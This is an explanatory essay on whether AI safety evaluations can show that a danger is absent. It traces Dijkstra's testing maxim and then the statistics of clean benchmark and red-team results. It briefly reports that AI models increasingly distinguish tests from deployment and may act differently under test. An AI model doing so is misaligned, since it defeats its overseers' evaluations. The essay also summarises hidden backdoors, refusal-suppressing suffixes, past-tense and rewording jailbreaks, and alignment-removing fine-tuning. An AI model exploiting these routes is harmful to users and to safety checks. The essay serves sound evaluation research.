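# "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs" as an argument against AI safety evaluations

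## The maxim and the argument made from it against AI evaluations

"Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" is a maxim about computer programs from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said it in October 1969 at a software engineering conference in Rome sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. A bug is a fault in a program, and testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. One wrong output proves that the program has a bug, but even a thousand right ones don't rule out a failure on some input nobody tried. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the conference report, prints the remark as a reply to the American computer scientist Alan Perlis, who thought that a number of well-chosen test cases would settle whether a program was correct and that the hard part was choosing them. Dijkstra thought that programmers also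 have to reason about a program's structure.

Critics of AI safety evaluations now make the same argument. A large language model, the kind of AI system that answers questions and writes text or code, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Before releasing a model, developers usually test it for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and cite the results as evidence that it is safe enough. Critics reply that such tests can reveal a danger but cannot show that there is none. Some add that when the stakes are high, the remedy is mathematical proof.

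### Testing and proving

In an evaluation, someone gives an AI model a set of tasks or prompts and scores its outputs for a capability or a kind of behaviour. A driving test is similar, in that an examiner scores half an hour of driving and the licence covers roads and weather the examiner never saw. A benchmark is an evaluation that gives every model the same standard tasks so that people can compare the scores.

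Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the word to military war games and then to cybersecurity, and describes its meaning in AI as still fuzzy. Typically, testers get a list of things the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics, to see whether it will do any of them.

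A test, benchmark or red-team exercise gives a clean result when nobody observes a failure. People want to use a clean result to draw a conclusion about the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs the system receives in real use and how often it receives them. The test inputs never quite match these.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A lift's specification might require the doors to stay shut unless the car is standing at a floor. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by a machine, that a system meets its specification for every input covered. A chessboard puzzle shows how a proof can cover every case without trying any. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from the board, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, one black and one white, but the missing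 corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. This proof assumes that no domino is cut in half. Everything a proof takes for granted, including its stated assumptions, the proof checker and the hardware, is called its trusted base.

Software engineers often use "verification" to mean proof, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as "assessing if the system works as specified" and includes red-teaming in it. It also gives such methods a role in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

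### The argument with the software analogy

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025), who work in security studies at Charles University in Prague, openly borrow the argument from software. They ask what makes developers' safety claims about language models believable. A developer first adjusts a model so that its answers match human preferences, which the field calls alignment. A red team then looks for gaps, the developer does more alignment training on what the red team found, and the cycle repeats.

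Spelda and Stritecky start with ordinary programs to explain why the testing half of this cycle cannot end in a guarantee. Each additional branch in a program can double the number of routes through it, so the number grows exponentially and soon exceeds what even many computers working in parallel can run. Symons and Horner named this the "path-complexity catastrophe" in 2019 work that Spelda and Stritecky rely on. A tester who runs some of the routes and computes a reliability figure from them is making an inductive prediction about the rest. That prediction requires an assumption about how errors are distributed across the whole program, and the tester cannot observe that distribution.

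They apply the same reasoning to language models. One can try to predict from a limited sample of responses whether a model will answer as intended "on all future occasions", they argue, but the prediction will not be a verifiable guarantee. The unit changes from routes through code, which Symons and Horner count, to occasions of use, but both cases involve an inference from a sample to a whole that nobody has seen.

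Proponents of the argument also cite evidence specific to language models. Users have found jailbreaks, prompts that make an aligned model break its alignment. Researchers have automated the search for strings of text that suppress a model's refusal when added to the end of a forbidden request, and the same strings work against several different models. Anyone who can fine-tune a released model can undo its alignment with fewer than 100 examples, so the model in use may no longer be the one the red team tested.

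### The same point without the analogy

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) draws a similar conclusion from the generality of the models. Users can combine tasks at will, for example by asking for the solution of an equation as a poem in Latin. Each way tasks can vary adds a dimension to the space a tester has to cover, and the number of samples needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten samples are enough to cover one dimension, covering ten dimensions takes ten billion samples.

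Burden's criticism of red-teaming is more specific. He grants that it is a powerful way to find routes to misuse and to establish that a particular dangerous behaviour exists. But when a red team finds nothing, he quotes Carl Sagan's "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to argue that a problem may still exist. He is not much more reassured when the team does find a fault. Developers respond by training the model further, and since nobody can say what else that training has altered, the result is in effect a new black box. Such training has lowered scores on some benchmarks, and it does not seem possible to predict which. The evaluation therefore has to start again, a new round of red-teaming typically finds new faults, and the cycle repeats. Both criticisms rest on Burden's view that the purpose of evaluation is to predict behaviour. Red-teaming tests whether a behaviour is possible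 at all, which is little help in predicting when it will occur.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations give a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to poor elicitation, the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. They say people should therefore not mistake evaluations for "guarantees of safety".

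*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that part of the difficulty is that somebody will be trying to make the system fail. Red-teamers can miss serious failures that a more skilled attacker later finds. Someone may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. As an example, the paper says that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

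The point now appears in an online textbook on AI safety. Its section *Limitations* states that evaluations can confirm a capability but cannot conclusively prove that one is absent, and does not mention Dijkstra or bugs.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with over 100 contributing experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) go beyond the logical point and describe how testing before release currently falls short. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. Many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are supposed to measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets a model reach correct answers by shortcuts. Models can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points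 more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. For instance, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past safety training. Bengio and colleagues add that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

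### Six premises

These versions emphasize different points, but the full argument, from the limits of testing to the need for proof, uses the following premises.

1. There are too many inputs to try them all.
2. Success on the inputs that someone tried says little about the inputs that nobody tried.
3. A specification fixes what counts as a failure.
4. Safety requires no failures at all, not merely few.
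5. People can understand the system from the inside, so a proof is available.
6. The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

The number of inputs matters because testing every input would itself be a proof. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the maxim, notes that Dijkstra accepted this for functions with a finite set of inputs. But a sample can be informative even when it is a tiny share of the whole. Pollsters question a thousand people out of many millions, and when they get a result wrong, the size of the population is not the cause. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that results on tested inputs reveal little about untested ones. In a language model, an untested input can be almost identical to a tested one and still produce a different result. *Limitations* cites research in which performance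 varied by up to 76 percent with seemingly trivial changes to the format of the examples in a prompt.

The premise about specifications seems safe for a program that sorts a list, because the output is either in order or not. Testing and proof both depend on this premise, since a tester needs a rule for scoring an output and a proof needs a statement to prove. For a language model, the nearest thing to a specification may be a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, as in the alignment methods that Spelda and Stritecky describe. CSET lists what it means to "break" a model among the open questions of red-teaming.

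The critics differ most over the premise that safety requires no failures at all. Much of the rhetoric about guarantees suggests it, but Dalrymple and colleagues discuss letting society limit how often per year adverse events of a given size may occur, which would permit some failures. They also admire how theory made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade, though not to zero.

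Proof would be a realistic alternative to testing if developers understood how the system works internally. A programmer in 1969 could reason about the text of the program, but the developer of a learned system has billions or trillions of numerical parameters that training has adjusted. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

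The last premise usually goes unstated in software testing, because a sorting program does the same thing for a tester as for a customer. Unlike the others, it favours testing, because it means that a clean result shows the program handles the tested inputs correctly, which is the one conclusion Dijkstra's maxim leaves intact. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for AI models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. If a model acts on that distinction, a correct answer in a test may not even show what the model would do with the identical request from a customer.

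### Two conclusions

People draw two different conclusions from this. The modest one is that a clean result is not a guarantee. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so its results are a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. The modest conclusion requires only that some inputs went untested and that the results for the tested inputs do not logically settle the rest. One can accept it and still value tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, calls red-teaming a recognised pillar of AI risk assessment while noting that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

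The strong conclusion is that evaluations cannot support a safety claim, so developers need proof instead. This conclusion requires nearly the whole list to hold. "Not a guarantee" becomes "no support" only if success on the tested inputs is almost no evidence about the others, or if safety tolerates no failure, which would make evidence of a low failure rate irrelevant. Proof also requires a specification, and a system that people understand well enough to prove that it meets the specification.

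Most critics do not take that last step. Spelda and Stritecky hold that the trustworthiness of these systems "can only be imperfectly tested instead of guaranteed", and ask for more open and participatory security practices. Barnett and Thiergart advise against relying on evaluations as the main way to ensure safety, and concede that the limitations they describe remain unsolved. Burden wants better evaluations. Instead of reporting the percentage of a set of mazes that a system solved, as is current practice, he would estimate the largest maze it can reliably solve, because that estimate supports predictions about mazes outside the set.

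Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to the strong conclusion. They argue that "approaches based only on experimental tests are insufficient" for the guarantees they have in mind. For more dangerous systems, they expect developers to need a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, to prove that the system is safe. But they concede that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that it keeps operating in the same conditions. The figure may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. This is an objection to an assumption behind the figure, so tests can still support a safety claim where the assumption is sound.

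Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes an argument of the stronger kind, which concludes from sound criticisms of safety benchmarks that the benchmarks are nearly worthless. She accepts the criticisms but denies that the conclusion follows, because what an evaluation establishes depends on whether the sample is large enough, whether it resembles deployment, and whether passing shows more than that the model has learned to pass.

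## Dijkstra's multiplier: why trying inputs could not establish correctness

The maxim comes from a discussion of how to make programs correct, in which Buxton and Randell print remarks by three speakers in a row. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, said it is easy to prove that testing a program exhaustively is futile, and that even testing it by sampling is. But he thought tests could establish the starting cases of a proof by induction. The tests would show that the program works on certain data, and the proof would show that it then works on any data. Perlis expected well-chosen test cases to be enough. He said that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that the proof would follow from the choice of cases. Dijkstra replied with only the maxim. The editors later arranged transcripts and working papers under headings, so the three may not have spoken in exactly this order.

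Perlis later argued, with De Millo and Lipton in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that formal verification would not play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics.

Later in the printed discussion, a speaker named Lucas described an attempt to prove that an IBM compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, allocated storage correctly. The attempt exposed an error that the compiler's writers and the product test had both missed. Someone asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, and Lucas replied that nobody knows, because a compiler writer cannot foresee what every user will do. Another participant asked whether programmers could test the worst case, as engineers do, but Lucas saw no way to specify one. An engineer who puts a very heavy load on a bridge learns something about every lighter load, but a program's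 inputs have no such order from easy to hard.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) has the better-known wording, that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". The notes are dated August 1969, two months before Rome, but this text is the second edition, from April 1970, so it does not settle which version came first. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra said that testing shows the presence of bugs "very effectively", words that people who quote the maxim usually leave out. In both texts the sentence concludes an argument about a multiplier.

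### Thirty thousand years of multiplication

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. Each number can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications. The machine did about 2^14 of them a second, so trying them all once would take about 2^40 seconds, or nearly 35,000 years. *On the reliability of programs* rounds this to 30,000, and Dijkstra claims only "more than 10 000 years" in the *Notes*.

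Modern computers could try every input to Dijkstra's multiplier. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand such processors would need five hours. But the same thousand processors would need about 10^19 years to try every input to a multiplier that takes two 64-digit binary numbers.

In Dijkstra's view, testing a sample of inputs is not enough, because it can miss whole classes of critical cases. Suppose the circuit fails whenever the first factor is one particular number. It then gets 134 million different products wrong, yet a million random trials have less than a 1 percent chance of hitting one of them. Such a rare fault would hardly matter if programs picked their factors at random, but a program that multiplies by that number in a loop will get the wrong product every time.

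The 30,000 years also mean that a machine that did nothing but multiply for ten years would perform only about one in 3,500 of the possible multiplications. Dijkstra found it funny that he still required it to be able to do all of them correctly. He required this so that programmers could ignore the particular numbers. Someone who writes "multiply x by y" is thinking about the product of x and y, whatever their values. If the circuit failed on some pairs, every programmer would have to check that none of those pairs could ever arise, and nobody could reason about a program in terms of variables any more.

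Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. With a thousand components that are each 99 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is less than one in 20,000.

All this applies to a tester who treats the multiplier as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Dijkstra concluded that we have to look at how the mechanism works inside. A pupil who knows the hundred products of single digits and the rules for carrying can multiply numbers of any length, so a teacher can check the table and the rules without testing every possible multiplication. Similarly, someone who studies a mechanism's structure may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

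Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) sets aside the goal of establishing the correctness of "arbitrary, given programs" and seeks a subclass that people can understand without excessive reasoning. He called these programs "intellectually manageable". The programmer builds them from parts and clearly separates what each part does from how it does it, so that the number of cases to consider adds up instead of multiplying. Ten independent choices between two options then require 20 small arguments rather than 1,024. He thought this could eventually reduce the number of necessary test cases to zero.

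### Tests that do show absence

The word "never" is too strong for small finite domains. In *3 months of waiting*, a post on a programmers' mailing list, sarn (2020) quotes a programmer who tested his number-printing routine on every 32-bit floating-point number, which he said takes perhaps 30 minutes. At the same speed, testing every 64-bit number would take about 245,000 years.

Testers can also set their own limit on input size. *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, by Coppit, Yang and colleagues, describes a technique that tries every valid input up to that limit. Early research suggested that it could reveal faults in small systems with simple inputs, but its value for larger systems was unclear.

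According to *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, even testing every input falls slightly short of a proof. The tests run on a physical computer, which a stray alpha particle can disturb, and the surrounding hardware and operating system may be in a different state the next time the program runs. This is a small worry for most purposes, but it will matter for proofs too.

Testers can also use their knowledge of the program to choose a few inputs. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the simplest method, which is to divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is correct for one member of a class is correct for all of them, and then test one member of each class.

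Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved a general theorem of this kind about rules for choosing sets of tests. A rule is reliable if the test sets it allows either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of the sets it allows fails. If a rule has both properties and one of its test sets passes, the program has no error. Otherwise, some allowed set would fail because the rule is valid, and then every allowed set would fail because the rule is reliable.

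The theorem supports Perlis's conclusion only if somebody shows that the rule is reliable, a requirement he had not allowed for. Goodenough and Gerhart say that the practical use of their theorem depends on this. Some obvious rules fail, including the rule of testing every path through the program. Suppose a program is supposed to return the absolute value of a number but simply returns the number. It has only one path, and a test with 3 covers that path and passes, although −3 gives the wrong answer. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, refined the idea by grouping inputs so that if one input in a group fails, they all fail, and a single test is enough for the group. To know that a group has this property, a tester has to know something about the program or its likely errors. Perlis was right that a few tests can be enough,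 but showing that they are enough takes an argument about structure, as Dijkstra wanted.

### Proofs about an ideal machine

Dijkstra knew that proof, his alternative to testing, had a gap. The *Notes* contain a proof that a short program finds the remainder when one whole number is divided by another. People used to object to such proofs because real computers limit the size of whole numbers and round fractions. Dijkstra replied that someone who proves a program correct for an ideal world should not be amazed if it goes wrong on an imperfect machine, and that the programmer should state as axioms the properties the proof needs. The remainder program, for example, repeatedly doubles one number until it exceeds *a*, the number being divided, so it needs exact arithmetic only on whole numbers from 0 to 2*a*.

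Dijkstra illustrated the point with a mistake of his own. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they treated two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. They meant to help programmers whose calculations never settled on an exact value. But a could then equal b, and b equal c, without a equalling c. This made the test for equality almost useless, and they soon changed it back.

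On this view, a proof holds for any machine with the listed properties, but someone still has to find out whether a particular machine has them. For multiplication, that means returning to the question of whether the multiplier multiplies correctly. Dijkstra also remarked that circuitry, unlike programs, is subject to wear and tear. The properties he listed are part of what is now called the trusted base.

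### A language model in place of the multiplier

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts exactly 100 tokens long, compared with about 10^16 inputs for the multiplier. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 prompts, and real prompts are often much longer. A model's output is also usually partly random, so even one prompt may need many trials.

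The premise that nobody can try every input is therefore true. A huge number of inputs rules out exhaustive testing, but it leaves open whether correctness can be established another way. Encryption software, for example, multiplies numbers 2,048 binary digits long, and there are about 10^1233 pairs of those. People trust the results because they understand how multiplication works.

The multiplier also had a perfect specification, since everyone agrees what a product is. Dijkstra anticipated the objection that in real life people often don't know exactly what a program should do. He replied in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* that some broad characteristics are known precisely even if others are still open. This helps a little with a language model. A developer can state exactly that an answer must have fewer than 500 words, but "must not help anyone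 cause serious harm" is not exact, and safety evaluations are mostly about inexact requirements like this one.

Dijkstra's reason for demanding perfection applies only partly to language models. A single exception to multiplication would undermine a programmer's reasoning, but few people rely on a chatbot's answers in that way. The p^N formula is more relevant, because developers now have models carry out tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic when a model can notice and correct its earlier mistakes. The better reason to worry about rare failures in a language model is that some users look for them, whereas nobody was trying to make the multiplier fail.

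### Do paths matter in a network?

The argument that Spelda and Stritecky borrow counts paths through a program instead of inputs. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, put numbers on it. A program of M lines with an if-then statement every N lines has 2^(M/N) paths. They estimate that N is about ten, so a 1,000-line program has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. At one path a second, testing them all would take about 10^13 times the age of the universe. They put the practical limit at around 300 lines. (They give such a program about 10^8 paths, but 2^30 is nearer to 10^9.)

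Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider some possible solutions. Automated tests limited only by the speed of light would still take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe. Running tests in parallel does not work for programs such as climate simulators, where each step depends on the whole history before it. They say that running the software for a long time and analysing its failures statistically is worthwhile, but that the statistics describe observed behaviour and do not show how errors are distributed through the code. This last objection is limited, because a user who wants to know how often the software will fail in the same kind of use does not need to know where in the code the errors are.

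They also grant that not every path needs a test. Nobody has to test a car's airbag software at over 300 miles per hour. But an untested path in a pacemaker might kill the patient, so designers give typical pacemaker software very few paths.

This description hardly fits a neural network. A typical language model produces each token by doing multiplications and additions with the same layers of parameters, and the prompt changes the numbers but barely changes the sequence of operations. Symons and Horner say that Newton's theory of motion and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism have a path complexity of 1 because they contain no conditionals. By the same count, many neural networks have a path complexity close to 1.

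A common component of neural networks passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, which is a small if-then statement. A thousand of these components can be on or off in up to 2^1000 combinations. But the component's output changes gradually as its input crosses zero, whereas a branch in a program can lead to code that does something unrelated. Some models also send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, and the software around a model, including its filters and tools, has ordinary branches.

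So the path argument does not carry over as it stands, and Spelda and Stritecky need only the weaker analogy between samples of code paths and samples of responses. If a network has only one path, a single prompt covers it but shows almost nothing about the next prompt. The faulty absolute-value program also had only one path. Networks are hard to test because they have so many possible inputs and because billions of parameters turn those inputs into outputs in complicated ways.

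### Whether training makes untried inputs safer

Learned systems have one advantage over ordinary code, in that their results on some inputs can be evidence about others. A programmer can write a correct rule for most of the calendar and a wrong one for 29 February, and correct results on other days are no evidence about that one. In a network, the same parameters contribute to many different answers, and developers train them in the hope that what works on the training examples will also work on new ones. Developers measure this generalisation by holding back some data during training and scoring the system on it afterwards. A high score is direct evidence of how the system will handle new inputs from the same source.

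Alignment training also depends on generalisation. Spelda and Stritecky describe how developers ask people to rank some of a model's outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model scores outputs that nobody ranked, and the developers use those scores to adjust the first model. If the training generalises well, a sample of good answers is stronger evidence about the model's other answers than a sample of correct runs is about an ordinary program's other runs. But Spelda and Stritecky think it is difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that the reward model doesn't learn the wrong thing from the rankings.

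Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a network fail, are the main evidence against relying on generalisation. An attacker can often make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing each pixel too little for a person to notice. Similarly, automated searches have found strings of text that suppress a language model's refusals. Jailbreaks may have a related cause. Spelda and Stritecky report a hypothesis that some jailbreaks work because alignment training failed to generalise to abilities that the red team never found, and others because they set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

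These findings are compatible with a high score on held-out data. A classifier can label 98 percent of new photographs correctly even when almost every one of them could be misclassified after some very small change, because random changes seldom produce these errors and a deliberate search does. How well success on tested inputs predicts success on an untried input therefore depends a great deal on who chooses the untried input. The inference is often better founded than in ordinary code when ordinary users ask the sort of thing the testers asked, but it is poorly founded for an attacker's input, however many ordinary prompts the model has passed. Even ordinary users can stray from what the testers tried, since a harmless change of format is sometimes enough to alter a model's performance.

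### Weights that nobody designed

Dijkstra would have blamed this on treating a mechanism as a black box. But his remedy assumed a programmer who could design the mechanism's internals. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* advises writing the proof alongside the program, and warns that those who leave the proof until the program is finished can expect severe trouble.

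The developers of a language model are in that position from the start. They choose the number of layers, the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights, which are the network's parameters, but nobody assigns a job to any particular weight or group of weights. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for being easy to reason about. Researchers can read every number in the network, so it isn't literally a black box, but they have no equivalent of the multiplication table and the rules for carrying that would let them check a few cases and infer the rest. A trained network is much closer to the "arbitrary, given programs" that Dijkstra had decided not to try to prove correct.

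## A benchmark of 520 prompts with no failures: what a clean result shows

Without such rules, testers have to infer a model's behaviour on untried prompts from its behaviour on a sample. Statisticians can work out how strongly a sample supports that inference, even when the sample contains no failures.

Suppose a developer runs AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and the model refuses every time. If the model's long-run failure rate on prompts like these is p, it passes n prompts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a failure rate of 5 percent would pass all 520 less than once in 100 billion attempts, so the clean result practically rules that rate out. A failure rate of 0.1 percent remains quite possible, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 on 59 percent of attempts.

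Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on the failure rate, p, at the value that would produce a clean result only 5 percent of the time. For n prompts, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 520 prompts is 0.57 percent, or about one failure in 174. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n. Kaur traces this shortcut, the "rule of three", to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

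The 0.57 percent is usually called a 95 percent upper limit. Strictly, this does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being lower, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test. But someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would get nearly the same limit.

### What the limit takes for granted

The calculation assumes the 520 trials are independent. If all the prompts were rewordings of a single request, the developer would learn little beyond how the model handles that request. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, because their writers build many prompts from the same templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.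 The rule of three then gives a limit of about 2 percent, although Kaur warns that using the corrected number in the formula is only an approximation.

The failure rate also depends on whether each prompt or each answer counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the report Anthropic published with its model Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This supports an estimate of the share of prompts that can produce such an answer. But users receive individual answers, and the report does not give the number of bad answers among the 1,640.

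The scorer has to be reliable too. In large evaluations it is often another language model, and language models make mistakes. If the scorer detects only half of the harmful answers, the 0.57 percent limit from a clean result applies only to the failures it would detect, and the true failure rate could be twice that limit.

The most doubtful assumption is that the test prompts resemble the prompts a model receives in deployment. Without some link between the two, a clean result puts no limit on failures in deployment, because every failure could come from a kind of prompt that the benchmark hardly contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to.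 We don't know whether they resemble the prompts of real attackers, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

In deployment, someone may also ask the same thing far more often than a test does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small language models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models, answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 percent of them produced at least one. A request that produces a harmful answer once in 5,000 attempts barely raises the failure rate per answer, but an attacker who can keep asking can exploit it.

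Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around any safeguards. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewording. A benchmark that included only the original would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

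### Telling 1 percent from half a percent

The upper limit of 0.57 percent does not distinguish between the rates below it. Developers often have a narrower question, such as whether new training has halved the failure rate. To answer it, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one failure rate divided by its probability under the other.

A model that fails on 1 percent of prompts has a 25 percent chance of passing 138 in a row, and a model that fails on 0.5 percent has a 50 percent chance. Someone who thought the two failure rates equally likely beforehand should therefore think the lower rate twice as likely as the higher after seeing a model pass 138 prompts, and about 14 times as likely after seeing it pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench.

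The same benchmark is much weaker evidence about rarer failures. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520, and one that fails on 0.05 percent has a 77 percent chance. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent after a clean result.

The table gives Kaur's figures for four failure rates. Its last column multiplies each rate by a billion uses.

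| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to favour half that rate by two to one | Clean prompts needed to make a lucky pass less than 5 percent likely | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 10,000 |

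Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many prompts. Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly have at most 100,000 independent prompts. A clean result on that many cannot give even two-to-one evidence for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer who could run a million prompts would lower that threshold only tenfold.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which requires 915 clean prompts if the dangerous rate is 1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. Comparing two models takes more testing because both results are subject to chance. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Running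 AdvBench's 520 prompts on each model gives about a 23 percent chance.

The 0.77 is close to 1 mainly because the two rates it compares are close together. The same clean result favours a rate of 0.05 percent over one of 1 percent by more than 140 to one, so a developer who feared that a model might fail once in a hundred prompts would learn a lot from it.

Kaur also finds that at a failure rate of 1 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than no failures would be. At 0.1 percent, a single failure favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to one. But Dijkstra's maxim fully applies to the question of whether a model can ever produce a certain answer.

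Kaur works at APIsec, a security-testing company, so she has a professional interest in how people value such tests. But she claims no new mathematics, and anyone with a calculator can check the algebra.

### Skilled attacks instead of more prompts

The same formula applies when testers choose their prompts as they go. Suppose a red-team campaign would break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or nine to one in favour of the acceptable model. A tester with a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. A failed campaign is much stronger evidence than a single clean prompt because the campaign would probably have broken the dangerous model, while either model would pass nearly every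 prompt on the list.

Even when a campaign has a high success rate, its failure is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the campaign breaks dangerous models more often than acceptable ones. If it breaks dangerous models 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 85 percent of the time, five failed campaigns together give less evidence than one failure of the better campaign. Kaur therefore objects to reports that give only an attack success rate, because readers can't tell from it how well the attack separates dangerous models from acceptable ones.

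In this calculation, a whole campaign counts as one trial, because an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has not run a hundred independent trials. A second trial would require a different person to start from scratch.

The 90 and 10 percent are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of a real red team. Developers could estimate the first number by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says they routinely build such models but almost never report the result. This estimate will be too optimistic if the model under test recognises tests and changes its behaviour but the reference model does not. The second number, how often a campaign "succeeds" against a model that is in fact acceptable, is harder to estimate.

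### Too few trials to claim absence

Developers also publish negative findings about dangerous capabilities, in which a model tried some tasks and failed them. Here a "success" by the model is the bad outcome, but the statistics are the same. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask how many trials, with how many successes, would justify concluding that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold, such as 1 percent of attempts. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

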